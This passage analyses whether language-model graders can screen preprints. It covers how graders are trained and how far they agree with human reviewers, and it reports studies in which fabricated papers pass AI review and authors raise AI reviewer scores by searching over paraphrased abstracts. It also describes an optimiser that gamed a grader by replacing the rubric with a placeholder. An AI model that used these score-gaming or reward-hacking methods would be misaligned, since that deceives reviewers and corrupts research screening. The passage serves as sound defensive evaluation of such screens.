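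Training a grader on citations gives different results from training it on reviewers' ratings. Zhao and colleagues' earlier model, NAIPv1, was trained to predict citation impact from a paper's title and abstract. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with impact but only 0.18 with reviewers' ratings. NAIPv2, trained on ratings, reached 0.28 with impact and 0.43 with ratings. So a grader trained on citations would favour papers likely to attract attention, which depends heavily on how fashionable the topic is. *Navigating Through Paper Flood* (2025) describes a partial correction, ranking each paper's citations only against those of papers from the same field and period. Even so, such a grader would give a low score to a sound paper on an obscure question, and preprint servers exist partly to host papers like that.

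For 126 of Huang and Zhou's papers, human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later citations, higher than any of the model's scores. The model's highest correlation was 0.38, when it scored papers in groups of five, but those scores agreed rather poorly with the reviewers'. It also gave higher scores to papers near the top of the list, so a builder using groups would have to shuffle the papers and repeat the scoring.

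A server's own moderation records suit this task better than any of these, because they show which papers moderators declined. But they also include the moderators' oversights. A grader trained to imitate arXiv's decisions would learn to pass most invented references, so a server would need to correct a sample of old decisions before training on them.

### Tuning through an interface

The strongest models are closed, and a server that uses one usually has only black-box access. Suppose it wants the model's score *f*(*x*) for paper *x* to move closer to the human score *s*. Training would shift the weights θ in the direction

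−2 (*f*(*x*) − *s*) × ∇<sub>θ</sub> *f*(*x*)

The builder can compute the first factor by getting a score and subtracting, but the second factor is a gradient through the grader, and computing it requires the grader's weights. Scores alone were enough in thatguysaguy's story because the judge was not the model being trained.

Some vendors will fine-tune a closed model on a customer's examples, computing the gradient and keeping the weights themselves. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on management research raised its accuracy at picking the better of two research pitches from 76% to 84%. The fine-tuned models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a preprint server could have moderators check only the uncertain cases. That works while nobody is gaming the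 model, but an author who games it well will get a confident pass, and moderators won't check the paper.

Without such a service, the builder can still edit the prompt, and software can automate the editing. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), is a leading example. It runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and gives the results, scores and any written feedback to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set and keeps it. When choosing which version to revise next, GEPA picks among those that did best on at least one example, not just the one with the best average. Later versions can therefore reuse what works in a prompt that handles an unusual kind of case.

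Across six tasks, including mathematics and multi-step question answering, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Reviewing papers was not one of the tasks. GEPA might suit it, since human reviews would supply detailed feedback, but those reviews are a much less consistent standard than the answer keys to mathematics problems.

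Automated search can also exploit flaws in the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the prompt of a model grading software from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader then stopped returning scores, and the surrounding program recorded each missing score as a 3. Because human scores clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric. A preprint screen needs to treat unreadable grader output as a failure, or an author could pass by submitting a paper that causes it.

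Calibrating the output is safer because it only moves the pass mark or rescales the scores, but it doesn't correct any mistakes in how the papers are ranked.

The remaining option is distillation, in which the builder collects the closed model's scores for thousands of papers and trains a smaller open-weight model to reproduce them. The server then has a grader that it can run cheaply and train further on human scores, and that no vendor can change or withdraw. But the small model also copies the large one's mistakes, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

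### From 80% agreement to 51.9%

Wahi's attempts to tune the software grader show how misleading a small set of examples can be. Senior engineers had scored 15 directories of code, and Wahi tuned the grader's prompt until the grader's scores exactly matched theirs on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the scores matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories.

Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. The 54 include the original 15, so if the prompt still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may be due to the labels for those 39 directories, which came from another language model rather than from engineers. Wahi had tuned that model to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, but small differences between two models are enough to prevent an exact match.

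Rewriting the rubric did not help on the full set. Wahi began at 46.3% agreement and spent four rounds tightening definitions, capping scores for known defects and adding verification steps, after which agreement was 42.6%. The rise to 51.9% came from making the model write its reasons before its score. A model writes from left to right, so a score that comes first cannot benefit from the reasoning that follows. The change adds no work and is worth making, although the gain amounts to five directories. It does not prevent leniency, since Huang and Zhou's prompt already asked for reasons first and still produced a 7 for a paper that every reviewer had given a 1.

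Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Tuning also inflates the measured rate, because the builder keeps whichever prompt happened to suit those 15 examples. A server should therefore set aside human-scored papers that neither the builder nor the optimiser sees. With 400 such papers, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

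## Checking that the scores track quality

Nobody can measure a paper's quality directly, so every test compares the grader's scores on the papers set aside for testing with a substitute for quality. The usual substitutes are human reviewers' scores, a conference's decision to accept or reject the paper, the citations it later collects, and errors the tester has planted in it. A grader can do well on any of these and still be unfit to screen preprints.

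### How far human reviewers agree

Human scores are the most common standard, and they are very noisy. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) assembled 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences. Reviewers' overall scores for the same paper had a Pearson correlation of 0.264. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.180 across all the papers under review at ICLR 2026, and 0.137 in a random sample of 60. One reviewer's scores can therefore account for about 7% of the variation in another's at ARR and 3% across all the ICLR papers (the squares of the correlations).

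Huang and Zhou's estimate for a single ICLR reviewer in 2025 was higher, at 0.33. This may be partly because Baumann and colleagues used scores from before the authors replied, and reviewers' scores tend to converge in the discussion that follows.

Decisions are noisy too. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Hatzel and colleagues recount that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and accepted roughly 15% of those the other rejected.

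Reviewers may be better at judging weak papers, which are the ones a preprint screen has to find. A retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS experiment concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. In the ARR sample, reviewers agreed more about rejected papers (0.408) than about accepted ones (0.210), although only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

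This noise limits how strongly any grader's scores can correlate with a single reviewer's. If each reviewer's score is a judgment that all reviewers share plus independent noise, a grader that reproduced the shared judgment exactly would have a correlation with a single reviewer of only 0.51 (√0.264) at ARR and 0.42 (√0.180) at ICLR. A low correlation with human scores is therefore weaker evidence against a grader than it looks.

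### Agreement with human scores

Hatzel and colleagues gave the 984 papers to six language models, four of them open-weight. They used five prompts, which ranged from a bare request for a review to ARR's guidelines with an instruction to act as a strict senior reviewer. ARR's scale runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The table gives each model's average distance from the mean human score and its correlation with human scores. The "best prompt" is the one with the highest correlation, so its error is sometimes larger than the average.

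| Grader | Error, average of five prompts | Error, best prompt | Correlation, average of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.281 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.180 |
| 2.5 for every paper | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |

The last row shows the results of a program that gives every paper 2.5, the average human score rounded to the nearest half point, without reading it. Averaged over the prompts, all six models' scores were further from the human scores than the program's were. With their best prompts, two models came closer than the program by 0.03 points or less, but Hatzel and colleagues identified those prompts after seeing the results, so a preprint server that had to choose a prompt in advance would probably do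 worse.

However, correlation matters more than error for screening. A server can correct for inflated scores by moving the pass mark, and the constant program has a respectable error even though it cannot tell any two papers apart. The models look better on correlation. Qwen3.6-35B's correlation of 0.281 is slightly above the 0.264 between human reviewers. But when a paper had several human reviews, Hatzel and colleagues compared the model with whichever review was closest to its score, which favors the model.

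Results also depended heavily on the prompt. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had an average error of 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model, or even for the same model on both accepted and rejected papers, so a preprint server cannot safely reuse a prompt that worked well with a different model.

Scores also varied when the same prompt was repeated. When Hatzel and colleagues ran the four open-weight models three times, at least one of the three scores differed for 40.5% of papers, and the gap was more than half a point for 22.1%. But it would be a mistake to choose the steadiest model for that reason, because a model that gives nearly every paper the same score will also be very consistent. Depending on the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's scores changed for 9% to 27% of papers and Qwen3.6-35B's for 52% to 85%, yet Qwen's scores followed human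 scores more closely.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, ran a larger test with nine open-weight models, drawing on a collection of about 28,000 papers with public reviews. The models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.15 at most. Their average scores ran from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and they rated their own confidence at 8 or 9 whether or not they were right. They were off by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers that humans had rated 7 to 10, but by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on those rated 0 to 3. The smaller errors on highly rated papers don't show that the models could recognise strong work, because a program that gave every paper an 8 would produce the same pattern. This is a serious problem for screening, since the papers that most need to be stopped get the most inflated scores.

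*Style over Substance?* reports a comparison that seems to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, over human reviewers. For each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, it held out one human reviewer's score, then measured how close that score and the scores from three language models came to the average of the other human scores. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the held-out reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

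But a program that gave every paper the overall average score, without reading any of them, would also beat a human on this test, because a constant has none of the noise in a single reviewer's score. If each paper has four reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.18, the program would get about 0.89. With Huang and Zhou's correlation of 0.33, it would get about 0.87. Claude's 0.882 falls between the two, so the comparison cannot show that Claude judged the papers better than a human did. Tests that measure a grader's distance from human scores should include this constant program as a baseline.

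### Predicting acceptance

Testers usually measure how well scores predict a conference's accept or reject decisions with AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of accepted papers that would pass against the share of rejected papers that would pass, for every possible pass mark. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Inflating every score by the same amount does not affect AUC, because the order of the papers stays the same.

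Baumann and colleagues measured how well the scores in real ICLR 2026 reviews predicted acceptance. A commercial detector had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully written by AI. On the 8,015 papers with at least one AI review and one other review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710.

Suppose a preprint server screens papers by score and sets the pass mark so that it wrongly holds 5% of the good ones. It would catch about 19% of the bad papers with an AUC of 0.710, and about 37% with an AUC of 0.822. These estimates assume that the scores of good and bad papers form two bell curves of equal width.

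The gap between human and AI scores is probably smaller than it looks, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores. The people making the decisions had also read these reviews, so a high AUC partly reflects how much the reviews influenced them. *Style over Substance?* avoids that problem because its models scored the papers separately from the conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUC was 0.71, which suggests that AI scores carry some information about which papers are accepted.

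The larger weakness is that conferences are much more selective than preprint servers. A grader with a perfect AUC for ICLR's decisions would hold many sound but modest papers that arXiv's moderators would post.

### Later citations

Citations can also serve as a measure of quality, since they come from people who had time to read the paper. Akella and colleagues report that their models' scores tracked later citations more closely than they tracked human scores, and suggest that the models might be useful for screening. But they counted citations over the five years after publication, so the papers were several years old. The models' training data may have included later work that praised or built on the successful ones. Recent papers would avoid this problem, but they have not had time to collect citations.

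Evidence on whether human reviewers' scores predict citations is mixed. Baumann and colleagues cite the NeurIPS 2014 retrospective, which found no correlation among accepted papers, whereas Huang and Zhou found a correlation of 0.57 for 126 papers drawn from the full range of scores. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, which leaves little variation for predicting citations. The difference suggests that scores can separate weak papers from strong ones better than they can rank the strong ones.

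### When AI reviewers share their mistakes

Averaging repeated runs of one model does not remove the errors it repeats, so a server might average the scores of different models instead. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the sample of 60 ICLR papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models' scores were also inflated, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans.

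High agreement between the models could simply mean that they were less noisy than people. The figures allow a rough check. If human and AI reviewers were all noisy measures of the same underlying quality, the correlation between a human and an AI score should be about the square root of the other two correlations multiplied together:

√(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.26

The observed 0.15 is well below that, so part of the two models' agreement was probably about something that human reviewers did not see or care about. But sixty papers is a small sample, and the models differed. GPT's correlation with human scores was 0.26, nearly twice the correlation between humans in the same sample, while Claude's was 0.12 and could have been due to chance.

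The text of AI reviews of the same paper was also more alike than the text of human reviews. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and compared the embeddings. Identical reviews would have a similarity of 1. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811, and AI reviews averaged 0.882. When the comparison covered only the weaknesses and questions that reviewers raised, the averages fell to 0.658 for human reviews and 0.835 for AI reviews.

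AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were, with a similarity of 0.646 for GPT and 0.553 for Claude, against 0.470 for humans. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, while no five-word phrase appeared in even 1% of the ICLR reviews.

Some of this similarity comes from giving both models the same prompt. In the real ICLR reviews, people had presumably used many prompts and models. The difference there was much smaller (0.486 for AI reviews of different papers and 0.467 for the rest), although it appeared in all 21 subject areas. Reviews with similar wording can also make different criticisms.

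Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases are at least spread across many people and partly cancel out, while a bias in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews. This also makes the model easier to game, because an author who learns what raises its scores on a preprint server can use that knowledge for every submission, which wouldn't work with a different human reviewer each time.

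### Planted errors

The tests described so far depend on somebody's opinion of a paper. A tester can avoid this by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many the grader finds. The AAAI team did this, and its system caught 64% of the errors.

In other planted-error tests, detection rates varied widely between systems. Hamroun (October 2026) had four models review 200 published articles, and they detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30. Because systems differ this much, a preprint server needs to test the particular model it plans to run.

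Combining systems helps much more with finding errors than with scoring. Together, all of Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors. Only one system has to point out a real error for the combined review to include it, but an average score can hide one reviewer's justified concern.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Deleting a detail doesn't create the kind of contradiction that can expose a wrong number. This is a problem for screening, because leaving out an unfavourable result is one of the easiest ways for an author to make a paper look better.

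The newest models still miss many of the issues in papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, tested 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding every issue in 46% of the papers, while no other model did so in more than 24.5%. On average, the models found half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. A grader with this weakness would let through a correct but trivial theorem that the author describes as a breakthrough.

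Finding an issue is also easier than judging how much it matters. Models correctly described only 41% to 56% of the issues they found, where a correct description had to include the right severity. A screen that rejects papers automatically has to judge severity correctly itself, whereas an author reading the feedback can decide how serious each problem is.

Detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms, because a grader that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for earlier error-detection tools.

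*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine learning papers with planted errors. To measure false alarms, it also ran each reviewer on the unaltered papers. Published papers contain real errors of their own, so a panel of three models classified every general complaint as a confirmed issue, a false alarm or ambiguous. A second panel decided whether a review had identified a planted error. Its members agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, because they only had to compare the review with a list of the planted errors. The first panel had no such list, so the false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate.

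Papers with planted errors also differ from many of the papers moderators face. The tester usually starts with a decent paper and damages one part of it, whereas the papers Ginsparg described, which a chatbot can produce in five minutes, aren't based on sound work.

### Papers about experiments that never happened

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested AI reviewers on entirely fabricated papers. GPT-5 chose machine learning topics, invented results, plotted them and wrote the papers. It used several tactics to make them convincing, including implausibly large improvements, selective comparisons, elaborate statistics, polished formatting and proofs with a hidden gap.

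Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers, and the panel's average score determined whether each paper passed. Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. One matched the conference's acceptance rate, and the other was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of human acceptance. Up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on the tactics used. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes that only AI reviewers passed the papers and that no conference accepted them. The reviewing models are also old now. But GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and no access to their feedback, so an author who could test drafts against the grader might do even better.

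The model reviewers often flagged concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. A preprint server that used only the score would miss these warnings. Reading the warnings might not be enough either, because the models' accuracy was barely better than chance when Jiang and colleagues asked them to look for fabrication.

*BadScientist* also includes a mathematical guarantee that shows what averaging can and cannot do. Let γ be the distance between the pass mark and the average score that the panel would give a paper over many repeated reviews. The probability that chance variation puts the paper on the wrong side of the pass mark is at most

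exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ))

where *M* is the number of reviewers, σ² is the variance of a single review's score, and *a* and *b* are the ends of the scale. Going from one reviewer to three cubes this limit, so a limit of 0.7 becomes 0.34. But the "wrong side" here means the side that disagrees with the panel's own long-run average. If all three models overrate fabricated papers, adding reviewers makes the panel more certain to accept them.

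The pass mark also adds some uncertainty. By another of their formulas, 200 calibration papers determine the share of submissions that will pass only to within about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. A screen meant to hold 5% of submissions would need a much larger sample.

Some fabrication may be impossible to detect from a PDF, however good the model. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* summarises a study of hidden flaws in research done by automated systems. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give about 50%. When they also had records of how the work was done, their accuracy rose to 81.5%. Most preprint servers receive only the manuscript, so a grader's failure to spot invented data may reflect missing evidence more than poor judgment.

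### Useful reviews and reliable verdicts

King and Worthington found that former journal editors preferred AI reviews 87% of the time, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The figure represents 26 of 30 judgments, and the editors did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, according to Turner. The human reviews were also unusually good, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey had rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

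King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the AI reviews. The reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. But survey respondents at AAAI had thought AI reviews were more prone to technical errors than human ones. Two earlier comparisons also conflicted. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington's use of a later model may partly explain their stronger result.

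But unlike the tests of scores, which compared verdicts, the experiment compared advice. The service tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful to the author, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the advice produced better papers.

A reviewer can write very useful comments and still be bad at deciding which papers to accept. Someone revising a paper can act on eight good comments and ignore two bad ones, but a reviewer reaching a verdict has to weigh all ten, and misjudging a single flaw can reverse the verdict. Claude's ability to write a better list of comments than a paid expert is therefore compatible with Baumann and colleagues' finding that AI scores barely followed human ones.

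The distinction also matters for King and Worthington's proposal that authors submit each paper with an official AI review and their reply to it. The evidence supports this part well, since authors would get detailed criticism in minutes and could dispute any errors in it. There is less support for the next step, in which the editor decides and calls in a human reviewer only if it seems necessary, because the experiment did not test whether AI reviews help editors decide correctly. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push papers towards "homogenous arguments and conclusions", which fits the similarity Baumann and colleagues measured.

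A verdict can also be accurate but easy to game. In the ARR sample, rejected papers were much shorter on average than accepted ones. A program that only counted words would therefore predict the decisions better than chance until authors found out and padded their papers. No author can game the program that gives every paper 2.5, but it cannot distinguish a good paper from a bad one.

Language models may depend on features like length in ways that are harder to see. None of the four standards can reveal this if the test papers come from authors who weren't trying to raise their scores. Baumann et al. and Hatzel et al. each had a model rewrite papers to suit an AI reviewer, and many of the scores rose, so the accuracy a server measures before launch may not last once authors know a model is reviewing their work.

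## How authors can raise a score without gradients

An author who had the grader's weights could compute how its score responds to every word of a paper. A language model first converts each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. If *e* is the vector for one word and *f* is the score, swapping the word for another whose vector is *e*′ should change the score by roughly

(*e*′ − *e*) · ∇<sub>*e*</sub> *f*

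where ∇<sub>*e*</sub> *f* is the gradient of the score as the numbers in *e* change, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A single backward pass through the model yields these gradients for the whole paper, so the author could estimate the effect of every one-word swap without scoring any of them.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, such as making a photograph 1% brighter. Words can't be changed that gradually, since no word lies 1% of the way from "suggests" to "proves". The direction that raises the score fastest usually doesn't lead to a word, and the nearest real word may be too far away for the estimate to hold, or may ruin the sentence. Attacks with gradients therefore use them to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted text and keep the one that works best. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial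 Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, estimates that GCG, a well-known attack of this kind on chatbots, takes about 250,000 runs of the model.

An author with black-box access can raise a score without gradients by asking a language model for several rewordings, scoring each, keeping the highest-scoring one and repeating the process from there. A gradient would only help choose which rewordings to try, and a language model is a fair substitute because nearly everything it proposes is at least readable. An abstract with 30 words that each have one acceptable synonym has over a billion versions, so the author can test only a small sample, and the gain depends on how well the best version in that sample scores.

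### The best of 16 versions

Suppose a grader's score for a paper is the sum of three parts:

score = *q* + *r* + ε

Here *q* is the quality of the research, *r* is the grader's response to the presentation, and ε is random noise. For a given wording, *r* stays the same each time the grader scores the paper, while ε changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a judge model's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise.

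An author now writes 16 versions of one paper without touching the methods, data or results, so *q* is the same for all of them. Let *r* vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.4 points and ε with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and all the draws are independent. These values are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy. Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of

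√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring of 16 versions therefore scores about 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 points more than a typical version.

The author submits the winner, and the server's grader reads it afresh. The winner keeps its *r* but gets a new ε, which is zero on average. To find out what the author keeps, we need to know how much of the 0.88 came from *r*. When two independent bell-curve quantities add up to a known total, each one's expected share of the total is proportional to its variance. The share of *r* is

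0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%

So about 0.57 points survive rescoring, and the other 0.32 were luck. (The two add up to 0.89 only because of rounding.)

The 64% does not depend on the number of versions, so the same calculation works for any size of search.

| Versions | Winner's average lead, in standard deviations | Apparent gain | Survives rescoring | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
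| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.58 |

The gain grows very slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. Going from 4 versions to 16 adds a lasting gain of almost a quarter of a point. Going from 256 to 1,024 adds less than 0.15 and requires 768 more readings.

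An author could also score each version several times and average the results. Averaging *m* readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3/√*m*. With four readings of each of the 16 versions, the apparent gain falls to 0.75, of which 0.66 lasts. Unlimited rereading would raise the lasting gain only to 0.71 (0.4 × 1.77). Using the same 64 readings on 64 different versions would yield a lasting gain of 0.75, although the apparent gain would be 1.17. Rereading can be better when the grader is noisier. If ε had a standard deviation of 0.8, reading 16 versions four times each would yield a lasting gain of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for reading 64 versions once each.

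A preprint server that tests its own grader this way has to rescore the winning version before reporting the gain. Otherwise, it would overstate the grader's weakness by more than half in this example.

A real search may raise the score less than the example does, because rewordings from one language model resemble one another, so 16 of them may behave like a smaller number of independent versions. But if an author starts the second round from the first round's winner, the new versions no longer come from the original pool, and the score can rise faster than the table suggests.

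The example also holds quality fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works out a case where quality varies. An imaginary writer can produce five outputs. The scorer is about right on the three common ones but gives its highest scores to two low-quality outputs, which the writer produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. A single draft has an average true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the best-scoring of eight drafts raises that average to 0.68, because the draft kept is usually the good output. As the number of drafts grows, the overrated outputs appear and get the top score, and with 1,000 drafts the average true quality falls to about 0.10. Choosing among a few drafts with a flawed score can therefore improve the work, even when choosing among many makes it worse.

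### Searching over real abstracts

Kaneko's Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack applies this kind of search to real papers and changes only the abstract. One language model, the attacker, writes eight paraphrases. A program discards any whose meaning strays too far from the original, according to an automatic similarity score. It also discards any that are much less predictable to a language model than the original, which is a sign of unnatural prose. The program puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper's source file. A second model reviews the full PDF eight times under a conference's official instructions, and the program averages the scores. The attacker then uses earlier paraphrases and their scores to write eight more intended to score higher. After 32 rounds, the program keeps the highest-scoring paraphrase from any round.

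That makes 256 paraphrases and 2,048 reviews per paper. With eight reviews per version and the noise assumed in the example above, luck would account for only about 0.08 points of the winner's gain. The attacker model also sees the scores, so it can do more than generate 256 independent paraphrases and pick the best. It can write new versions that share features with the high-scoring ones.

Kaneko collected 128 arXiv manuscripts for each of five conferences. Each manuscript was formatted for its conference but had not been accepted there, and the AI reviewers had given it less than half of the maximum score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 served as both reviewers and attackers, while two open-weight models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, served only as attackers. The table gives average scores at four of the conferences for the original papers, a baseline of ordinary paraphrases, and searches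 by the weakest attacker and one of the strongest, both of which saw only the abstract.

| Conference | Scale | Original | Ordinary paraphrase | Search with Qwen 3 | Search with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Giving the attacker the whole paper raised scores further, bringing Sonnet 4's ICLR average to 6.4. Scores were still rising late in the search. Part of the gain carried over to reviewers that the search had not used. On the ICLR papers, the AI reviewers' scores started slightly below the real human scores and ended about one to two points above them.

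The abstracts changed little in substance. Three doctoral students compared 64 of them with the originals and rated how well they preserved the meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. The abstracts produced by the search averaged 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. PAIR, an existing attack that also learns from feedback but has no rule about preserving meaning, averaged 0.5 to 0.7. So the filters helped preserve the meaning, and without them the search would probably have drifted into claims that the paper does not support. The reviews did not become noticeably warmer as the scores rose, so a moderator who read only the text of a review might not notice the manipulation.

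Kaneko concludes from the weak baseline that rewording alone achieves little and that the reviewer's feedback makes the difference. That may be right, but the baseline generated as many paraphrases as the search did, and Kaneko does not specify whether its score is their best or their average. If it is the average, simply picking the highest-scoring paraphrase could account for much of the gap, even if the attacker learned nothing from the scores. The baseline also suggests that chance explains little of the search's gain. Some papers picked for their low scores were merely unlucky and will score higher the second time without any edits. That effect should have raised the paraphrased papers' scores too, and they rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

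Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, independently applied Kaneko's method to recent unpublished preprints and found much smaller gains. Scores rose by 0.46 points out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer and by 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5. About a third of the papers gained a full point or more. Kaneko also used Sonnet 4 as a reviewer, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. The papers and review prompts also differed, and either might matter. Yang and colleagues got larger gains from their own method, which edits the presentation of the whole paper. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, a preprint server should treat Kaneko's figures as the high end of what authors can gain by searching over versions of an abstract.

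### Luck and real gains in a cheaper search

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, ran a similar search on a much smaller budget. In most settings, the search ran for five rounds, testing four rewordings per round with six reviews each, for a total of 120 reviews. Each paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. They tried three kinds of rewording on 80 rejected conference papers: paraphrases that kept the meaning, new abstracts written from a summary of the paper, and abstracts that exaggerated the paper's contribution. The reviewers were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

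To separate real gains from luck, Li and colleagues compared eight reviews of each original with eight reviews of the reworded version. With the best of the three kinds of rewording, the average score rose for more than 60% of papers. That figure alone is weak evidence, because even if rewording the abstract had no effect, the average would rise by chance for nearly half of the papers, and for more than half when each paper gets three attempts.

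Their stricter count is more informative because it accounts for chance. The scores of about 38% of papers rose enough to pass a statistical test. An ineffective edit would pass at most 5% of the time, or 15% over three attempts, so this success rate is far above what chance would produce. The papers that passed gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. These averages somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because papers whose scores also rose by chance were more likely to pass the test.

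The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, even though the experiments were unchanged. The strongest rewordings were also slightly less fluent than the originals by an automatic measure, so smoother prose alone does not explain the higher scores.

The scores of longer papers were harder to raise. Li and colleagues repeated the search on 20 published articles from the journal *Nature Communications*, whose abstracts make up about 1.5% of the text, compared with 3.5% for the conference papers. Four of the 20 passed the test with Gemini as the reviewer. One passed with GPT, which is the number expected by chance.

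Papers that the AI reviewer had firmly rejected were the easiest to improve. More than half of them passed the test, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. That would be a problem for screening, which is meant to stop the lowest-rated papers. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes the same pattern in rewrites of whole papers. Those that first scored 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those that first scored 8 to 10 lost 0.88. Some of the difference may be an illusion, because, as that paper warns, papers near the bottom of the scale have more room to rise, and an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

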